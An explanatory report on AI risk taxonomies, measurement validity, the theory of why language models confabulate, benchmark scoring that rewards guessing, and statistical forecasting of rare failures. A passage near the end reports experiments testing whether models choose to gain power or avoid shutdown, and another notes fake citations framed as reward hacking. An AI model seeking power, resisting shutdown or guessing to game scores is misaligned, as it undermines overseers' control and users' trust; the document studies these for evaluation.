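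The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The current version has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. Much of that growth reflects how finely each framework divides its risks. Thirteen frameworks added about 300 entries in December 2024, while nine added about 600 in April 2025. The database also contains repeats, for instance from three related DeepMind taxonomies from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

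### What most frameworks cover and miss

The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and coverage ranges from one to 20. An earlier edition gives a full breakdown. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, which they updated in April 2025, counted how many of the 65 frameworks then in the database mentioned each subdomain:

| Domain | Subdomains and share of frameworks that mention them |
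|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 17% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy 59%; attacks on AI systems 37% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information 37%; damage to the information ecosystem 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 57%; disinformation and surveillance 51%; fraud and targeted manipulation 40% |
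| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency 33%; overreliance and unsafe use 32% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power 41%; inequality and worse jobs 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 35%; governance failure 30%; competitive dynamics 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI goals that conflict with human ones 48%; lack of transparency 33%; dangerous capabilities 25%; multi-agent risks 5%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

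Only five subdomains appeared in more than half of the frameworks: unfair discrimination; loss of privacy; cyberattacks and weapons; lack of capability or robustness; and disinformation and surveillance. False or misleading information, the subdomain closest to confabulation, appeared in 37%. In the 2026 edition, multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, still appeared in only 7% of frameworks, and AI welfare in 3%.

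In the April 2025 edition, toxic content made up 8% of all entries and unfair discrimination 6%, although nearly twice as many frameworks mentioned discrimination. Frameworks that cover toxic content tend to split it into many types, such as hate speech, violence and pornography, so the share of frameworks is a better measure of agreement than the share of entries. But even this measure is imperfect, because the frameworks aren't all independent and related ones from the same organisation are counted separately.

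Frameworks can also appear to agree only because they use the same words. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. Lim and colleagues took the term "competitive dynamics" from the MIT repository for their Korean test set. In the repository, it means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. Lim and colleagues define it as a few companies monopolising AI and distorting competition in existing industries, which is a problem of too little competition rather than too much.

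### One false accusation under four schemes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a builder she is thinking of hiring. The chatbot invents a conviction for fraud. A website that compiles profiles of tradespeople then publishes the claim, and the builder loses work. In NIST's terms this is confabulation, and it becomes a problem of information integrity as the claim spreads. The other schemes handle it as follows:

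| Scheme | Where the case goes | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | Defamation, under societal risks | The injury to the builder's reputation | The model's error as the cause |
| AILuminate | Defamation | The false statement in the chatbot's reply | The website and the lost work |
| MIT repository | False or misleading information | Who or what caused it, and when | The builder as a distinct kind of victim |
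| EU Code of Practice | None of the four specified risks | Only a much larger pattern of such cases | The individual case |

AIR 2024 has a category for defamation, but it comes largely from rules about how people may use a model. These rules fit a user who asks for a smear better than one who asks an innocent question. A company that based its terms of service on the list could ban defamation and still do nothing to stop its chatbot from inventing criminal convictions.

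AILuminate holds the chatbot responsible. An evaluator who knew the builder had no conviction could mark the reply as a failure. But the score would be the same whether one person read the reply or a website showed it to 100,000, because the list describes only what the chatbot writes.

The MIT repository has no subdomain for defamation. Its privacy subdomain covers sensitive information that a system leaks or *correctly* infers, so an invented conviction doesn't belong there. The remaining option is the subdomain for false or misleading information, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains it mainly through people who come to hold false beliefs and may make harmful decisions as a result. The builder suffers most of the damage, even though he doesn't believe the claim and may never have used a chatbot.

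The causal labels for the chatbot's invention are AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Publication is a human decision, so the whole event would be labelled "other" for entity and post-deployment for timing. If the website's operators knew the claim was false, publication would be labelled intentional, and a reviewer might move the case from misinformation to malicious use, though the builder's loss would be the same. Slattery and colleagues say that domains can overlap, but their reviewers put each entry in the single most relevant one, so a search of either domain would miss cases filed under the other.

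Under the EU Code, one builder's lost work is far too small a harm to count as a systemic risk. A developer might have to consider false accusations if its model made them on a very large scale, but none of the four risks the Code specifies covers them.

None of the four schemes follows the claim from the chatbot to the website and then to the lost work. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) comes closer. It divides 32 risks into three stages: risk factor, hazardous situation and harm. For example, an AI model makes an error, the fact-checking tool gives a wrong verdict, and a user who trusts the verdict posts it and spreads misinformation. The builder's case would fit this sequence, and a researcher could try to measure each link.

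Yajima and colleagues tried their list on one fact-checking system and identified social harms, such as defamation, that they could not identify with STRIDE, an older security checklist based on six kinds of attack. But they had written their list for this type of product, so the comparison doesn't show how well such a list would work for chatbots in general.

### Whether independent coders agree

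If two trained people would put the builder's case in different categories, a count of cases by category depends partly on who did the counting. Researchers often test this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance can be large. If two coders each mark 10% of a set of passages as mentioning a risk, they would agree on 82% of the passages by chance, mostly because both would leave the same ones unmarked. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

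No one has published such a test for the MIT repository's own labels. Slattery and colleagues write that they have not formally checked whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomies. Two of them agreed on 21 of 23 articles in a screening trial, but they were deciding which articles to include, which is probably easier than sorting risks.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) nevertheless searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the taxonomy's 24 subdomains. A language model coded each relevant passage, and human reviewers checked every classification. These checks can catch the model's mistakes, but they don't measure whether two people working separately would choose the same subdomain.

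*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents, gives some evidence on how well coders agree, though for other categories. Two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. They agreed acceptably on the type of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed, and the researchers treat findings that depend on the failure labels as provisional. The lower agreement on failures makes sense, since news stories usually report who was hurt but may not explain what went wrong inside the system.

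Agreement can be higher when categories are well defined. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people classified how organisations responded to incidents and reached a kappa of 0.76 across 32 subcategories, though a response may be easier to identify than a risk. A language model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, at 0.84 and 0.88.

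Researchers increasingly use models to classify incidents, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept any category that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but it would not catch errors from a model that misapplied a definition in the same way every time.

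Small differences between categories in the coverage table should therefore carry little weight. With 65 frameworks, changing one label can move a subdomain's coverage by about 1.5 percentage points, so two judgements could account for the gap between concentration of power (41%) and environmental harm (38%). The gap between unfair discrimination (63%) and AI welfare (3%) is much too large to explain that way.

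The 2026 paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the repository's web page reverses these numbers. Matching subdomains by name avoids errors when combining data from the two sources.

### Long lists and short lists

People who favour long lists worry most about omissions. When the repository first came out, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough existing framework left out about 30% of the risks the team had found across all of them. A regulator who relies on one framework may never learn what it leaves out, and if many regulators use the same one, they will all miss the same risks.

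Company disclosures give this argument some support. Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies didn't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Without a standard list, companies seem to mention the risks they already know how to discuss.

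Saeri and colleagues admit that the evidence is indirect, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without acting on it. Their sample also leaves out several leading AI developers that weren't publicly traded. A longer list might just encourage companies to write a vague sentence about every heading.

The main objection to long lists is that they give the same space to very unequal risks. AIR 2024, for example, pairs each type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which produces 60 entries. A similar method produces 72 entries for privacy. Together these make up 132 of the 314 entries, so a company that spent equal time on each entry would spend 42% of its time on discrimination and privacy. It would also give discrimination by occupation as much time as an entry about weapons. The MIT repository has a similar limitation, since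 it doesn't record how likely or severe its risks are.

A taxonomy that covers more risks is not always better. AIR 2024 notes that Chinese rules against content such as "subverting state power" amount to censorship, so a taxonomy that includes every risk recognised by any government will include some categories that protect governments from their citizens.

A short list is easier to act on. A developer that has to assess four risks can hire specialists for each, design tests, and decide in advance what result would stop a release. If it tried to do this for 24 risks, let alone 314, it could put very little effort into each. Choosing risks by severity is also defensible, because nobody can undo a pandemic, whereas a website can correct a false accusation.

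But choosing risks by severity tends to leave out harms that are spread over many people. If a hiring tool unfairly denies interviews to 100,000 applicants, no single rejection looks like a catastrophe, and most of the applicants will never know what happened. The total harm could still exceed that of a serious accident. The EU Code partly addresses this gap by requiring developers to look for other systemic risks. The developer makes the first judgement about which risks to add, though, and has an interest in adding few.

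China's Framework 2.0 is one compromise. It keeps a broad classification but adds principles for grading risks, so that an organisation does not have to treat them all alike. Saeri and colleagues propose another, in which every company reports on a standard set of risks, plus others chosen for its sector and its role in developing or using AI. In their example, a hospital and a retailer use the same image-recognition model. The hospital should worry that the model detects skin cancer less accurately on darker skin, and the retailer that fraudsters will trick it into accepting returned goods.

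This approach seems more sensible, because a long list is useful for finding risks and a short one for assigning money and staff to them. Someone must still decide which risks matter most to a hospital or a retailer. Incident records are too incomplete for that, so Saeri and colleagues relied on the judgement of 272 experts.

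## What theory says about measuring these risks

Ranking the risks that generative AI poses to a hospital or a retailer requires measuring them first. Measurement theory, from the social sciences, deals with whether a score reflects what it is named after. Learning theory explains why language models confabulate and predicts which facts they will get wrong. Statistical theory describes the limits of what a test can show about failures too rare to appear in it.

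### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things they can't observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI have the same problem, because concepts like "bias" or "reasoning" are abstract and people disagree about what they mean. They adapt a framework from political science with four levels:

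1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the term.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to something observable.
3. The instruments are whatever produces the numbers, such as graders, their instructions, software and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

For harmful bias, the background concept is everything in NIST's broad category. Suppose a company (invented, like its figures below) uses a language model to summarise job applications for its recruiters. It decides to measure only whether the summaries favour one group of applicants, and counts a summary as favourable if it recommends an interview. Its instruments are two trained graders, a page of guidelines and a rule for settling disagreements. The score is the difference between the groups' shares of favourable summaries.

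Test designers often skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, which go almost straight from a general definition to a test. Both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves on questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they decided differently, the score mixes several concepts and nobody can say which one it measures.

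### Two verdicts on the same outputs

Suppose the company's model summarises 1,000 applications from each of two groups, with these results:

| Applicants | Group A: favourable summaries | Group B: favourable summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 600 of 800 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Inexperienced | 50 of 200 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| All | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Whether the model is biased depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used. If an unbiased system is one that gives both groups favourable summaries at the same rate, the model is biased, with a gap of 20 percentage points. It is not biased if the standard is that equally experienced applicants receive favourable summaries at the same rate.

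Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to locate the disagreement. They divide unfairness into three parts: the benefit or harm people receive, the "morally arbitrary" factors that shouldn't affect it, and the "morally decisive" factors that can justify a difference. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every level d of the decisive factors and any two groups s and s′. Here F is the distribution of the benefit b, so people who are alike in the decisive factors must have the same prospects whichever group they belong to.

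The second definition accepts experience as a justification, while the first accepts none. If group B has less experience because earlier employers discriminated against it, many people would reject that justification. Better graders or more applications wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept every number in the table. Truong and colleagues don't claim to settle it either, but their framework requires an evaluator to state which definition they chose. An evaluator who states this only after seeing the results can pick whichever definition gives the better verdict.

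### Kinds of validity

Social scientists use "construct validity" for the broad question of whether a score reflects its concept. Wallach and colleagues, building on earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach, describe seven kinds of evidence to look for. Applied to the job summaries, they might work like this:

| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and test look reasonable | A recruiter notices that the guidelines ignore faint praise |
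| Content | Whether they cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else | Disabled applicants object to summaries that call them "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Whether another accepted measure of the same thing gives similar results | A second team of graders finds a similar gap |
| Discriminant | Whether the score differs from measures of other things | The score doesn't simply track the length of the summary |
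| Hypothesis | Whether the score fits what people already know | The gap is larger in jobs that attract more complaints |
| Predictive | Whether the score predicts related events outside the test | Applicants with favourable summaries get more interviews |
| Consequential | What happens because people use the measure | The company closes the gap by making every summary useless |

The objection to "inspirational" comes from a real case. Wallach and colleagues had defined demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and the people they consulted pointed out that these patterns did not cover "inspirational". Graders who applied the original definition perfectly would still have missed it.

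Existing tests fail some of these checks. Scores on mathematical reasoning have correlated with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Truong and colleagues cite research in which toxicity measures ignored differences in dialect and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A developer that used such a measure to make its chatbot less hateful could suppress speech from the people it meant to protect.

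Two other kinds of validity matter when a test compares conditions. Internal validity is the degree to which the thing a researcher varied caused the difference in results. The table of job summaries has weak internal validity because the two groups may differ in ways other than experience. A researcher could do better by changing only the name on each application and running the model many times, since its answers vary from run to run. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and systems. A name-swapping experiment on 50 invented applications for accounting jobs might have excellent internal validity, but its results might not hold for real applicants for nursing jobs.

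The case for this framework rests on argument and examples. Wallach and colleagues don't show that tests designed this way predict harm better than others, and they concede that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough. Some developers reply that they already check their tests against labelled data. This is useful for checking the graders, but it can't show that the definition was wrong, because the labels depend on a definition too.

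### Why a well-trained model confabulates

Confabulation looks easier to define, since a birthday is either right or wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated pre-trained model will confabulate at some minimum rate on some facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

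The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It uses an estimate by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If the training text contains a million statements of someone's birthday, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, the estimate implies that about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be absent from the training text. A calibrated model has to generate such unseen birthdays about as often as they occur in real text. But the training text doesn't show which date is correct for these people, and only one of the 365 possible dates is, so almost all of the unseen birthdays the model generates are false.

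In its simplest form, the result is

confabulation rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. It holds with at least 99% probability over possible training sets. The last two terms are small if the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

The result depends on simplifying assumptions: the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, each contains at most one arbitrary claim, the model generates text without a prompt, and unseen claims are equally likely to be true on average. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without one of the regularity assumptions, the bound no longer constrains anything once the training set is large enough. It also distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes confabulate from the conclusion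 that it does so at roughly the rate of missing facts.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They considered treating the bound as an equation with precise coefficients, but focused on the qualitative pattern because the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting where a model will confabulate than how often.

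The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of confabulation. Models have often invented books and articles, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because most published titles appear several times in the training text, on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

### From generating answers to judging them

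Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to other errors and to models that can reply "I don't know". The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, started from the idea that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagined a test in which half the answers come from real, error-free text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if it counts an answer as valid whenever its own probability of generating that answer is above a cut-off of 1/E, where E is the number of possible false answers. They proved that

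generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's answers fall above the cut-off and how often real ones do.

The proof treats answers above and below the cut-off separately. Each false answer above it adds at least 1/E to the generation error rate but only half as much to the judging error rate, because falsehoods make up half the test. Below the cut-off, the judging errors are valid answers to which the model assigns low probability. A calibrated model generates answers from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. Valid answers can account for at most V/E of that probability, so false answers must account for the rest.

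A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If a model misjudges 10% of the answers in the test and δ is 1%, it must generate false birthdays at least 18.5% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 1%).

For one-off facts, Kalai and colleagues give a simple example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts more, including a term that shrinks as the number of training examples N grows:

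error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 7.7% with a million training examples, and it is 18% with 100 million. The theorem assumes that people's questions have the same distribution as the training data. Users would see more errors than it predicts if they asked mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they asked about celebrities.

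Some errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Letters are harder to count when a single token can span several of them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

The theorem doesn't make confabulation inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never confabulate. The theorem doesn't apply to such a program because it would be badly calibrated as a model of language. Post-training can also make a chatbot less calibrated, so the minimum confabulation rate for a pre-trained model may not hold for the chatbot people use.

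### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation persists through post-training partly because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it hasn't learned will get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, but it will still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

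OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to those results:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
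| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives wrong answers almost three times as often. With any of these penalties, it scores far lower. A model that never answered would score zero, which is higher than both models' scores.

If a wrong answer loses L points and p is the model's confidence in its answer, guessing raises the expected score only when p − L(1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust. They found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

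In a follow-up experiment, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a way to reduce errors on four leading models of late 2025. Each model attempted every question twice and gave an answer only if the two attempts agreed. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

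The experiment shows that scoring can change which model looks better, but not how much of the confabulation in actual chatbots comes from developers chasing accuracy scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess as causes but doesn't separate them empirically. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a new scoring rule won't supply a missing fact, though it might lead developers to build models that answer "I don't know" when they lack it.

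Models may also ignore the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models in the 2026 experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, but without the remedy all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which is worse than never answering.

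Another difficulty is that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that search documents before answering, asks questions without mentioning a penalty and applies a penalty of 4 afterwards. This tests how a product behaves as sold, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift, but a benchmark usually penalizes both equally.

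### What a test with no failures can rule out

Some failures are so rare that a test may not find any. Suppose each use of a system has the same unknown probability p of failing, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

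For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a completely clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. Applied to a service with a billion uses, it gives:

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000,000 |
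| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true failure rate could well be zero, but 12,000 trials without a failure can't distinguish that from a rate high enough to produce 250,000 failures.

This bound assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might produce 12,000 prompts by filling in each of 40 templates with 300 names. If all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, the test provides only 40 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 7%.

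A bigger problem is that test prompts are rarely a random sample of real use. Researchers write most of them, often in English and as single questions, whereas users make typing errors, switch languages and carry on conversations for hours. Suppose very long conversations make up 1% of real use, the model fails in 5% of them, and the test contains none. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05%, or 500,000 failures in a billion uses. That is double the supposed upper bound, and running more of the same prompts would only make the bound more misleading. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, since red-teamers choose prompts that are much more dangerous than ordinary ones.

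### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A pass or fail on a prompt gives little information, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and a prompt that produces a safe answer today may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to forecast failures that a test has not yet found. For each test prompt, it estimates the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

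These small probabilities accumulate over many prompts. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test that ran each prompt once would have a 37% chance of finding nothing.

Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce harmful output, and a larger service will receive worse prompts than a small test contains. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how much worse the worst prompt gets as the number of prompts grows. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing harmful output to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against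 the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit this line and extend it, so that with 1,000 test prompts, for instance, they can estimate how bad the worst prompt in 100,000 will be.

The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, tested this method on the company's Claude models by generating far more prompts than the forecast used. In its experiments on deliberate misuse, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over the full range of misuse forecasts for the worst prompt, the method made the dangerous mistake of underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

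In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested whether a model would make choices such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown when given different standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper bound. The extrapolation still depends on ten prompts, so an unlucky selection can skew the line, and the test may be too small to include the kind of prompt that matters most. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests they were based on, but going from a few thousand prompts to billions is a much larger jump.

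The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it would miss the long conversations in the earlier example, as a simple count would. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help more with ordinary users than with attackers, who change their prompts when the old ones stop working. They also propose running the forecast continuously on a live service, where the prompts are real and the developer could see the highest probabilities rise before the first failure.

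## Automated tests of models

Jones and colleagues start their forecasts from the results of an ordinary automated test, in which a program sends a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the unwanted replies. Such tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, but the results depend heavily on who wrote the prompts, who or what graded the replies, and how the scoring treats a refusal or an "I don't know".

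### Building and scoring a benchmark

The designers of a risk benchmark first define the risk, then write prompts that might bring it out and a rule for scoring the replies. Lim and colleagues did this for the 35 risks in their Korean test set. Experts wrote a tenth of the material, and crowdworkers used it as a guide for the rest. Three people labelled every item independently, a panel of experts looked for errors and missing context, and the team tried the test on five well-known language models. The set has 11,480 items in text, images, video and sound. It includes direct questions, role play and conversations that drift towards a risky topic, since a model that refuses a direct question may still answer it in character.

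Removing bad questions can be a large part of building a test. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 315 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped each question with four close variants. Four people tried each original question, and the team dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of the four answered correctly. An audit removed another 115 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key, which left 136, fewer than half. Designers who skip such an audit may not know how many of their questions have these faults.

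A program can mark multiple-choice answers simply by comparing letters. Free-text answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "4 July" and "the fourth of July", and people are too slow and expensive to mark hundreds of thousands of replies. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model to check each reply against the question and a reference answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis calls such a grader an "equality checker" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology.

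A grader can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as their grader and had a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers it marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejected correct answers, but reviewing only the failures can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted.

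### Short factual answers and supplied texts

One current test for confabulation is AA-Omniscience, which uses factual questions to measure a model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones.

The best model depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026). Voss used results from 7 November, ten days before the accuracy ranking, so the two comparisons may not include the same models.

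The 45% minimum is there for a reason, as three invented models show. Each gets 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| No answer | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Correct minus wrong | 25 | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 88% | 10% | 0% |

Model A ranks first if the score counts only correct answers, but model B ranks first if the score also subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Model C has the lowest hallucination rate, but it hardly ever answers.

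The last two rows show that a hallucination rate means little without its denominator. For a model that gets 45% of the questions right, a rate of 4.2% would mean 4.2 wrong answers per 100 questions if the denominator is all questions, but only 2.3 if it is the 55 questions the model didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%. If both use the same scale, a one-point gain in accuracy raises the index as much as a two-point cut in the hallucination rate. This discourages some of the guessing that accuracy alone would reward. But a developer can still raise a model's score by making it guess more, as long as the hallucination rate rises by less than two points for each point of accuracy gained.

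Questions like these can't test whether a model stays faithful to a text that the user supplies, such as a contract or a patient's records. To test this, an evaluator gives the model a document, asks for a summary or an answer, and has a grader compare each claim with the document. However, a summary can pass even if it leaves out a patient's allergy, because the grader checks only the claims that the summary makes.

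AA-LCR-25 is a narrower test that gives the model about 100,000 tokens of text with each question and marks the answer. In *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis corrected the answer key for two questions and updated the grader, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. It also increased the number of attempts at each question from 10 to 25, which narrowed the average 95% confidence interval from ±4.7 points to ±2.6.

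The same index compares companies that sell access to openly available models. Of 103 such services, 24 scored significantly below a copy of the model that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Some providers compress a model to make it faster or cheaper, and some introduce bugs. A customer who chooses a model for its published score may therefore get a less accurate version.

### Single-try and consistent accuracy

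Because a model's replies vary from run to run and with small changes to a question, Kelly and colleagues cut each of their 136 groups of similar questions to four and asked each of 18 models every question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of all replies that are correct. Consistent accuracy is the calculated probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct replies.

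The five most consistent models had single-try accuracy of 96% to 98%, but their consistent accuracy averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Models differed more in consistent accuracy than in single-try accuracy. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points in single-try accuracy and by 29.4 points in consistent accuracy.

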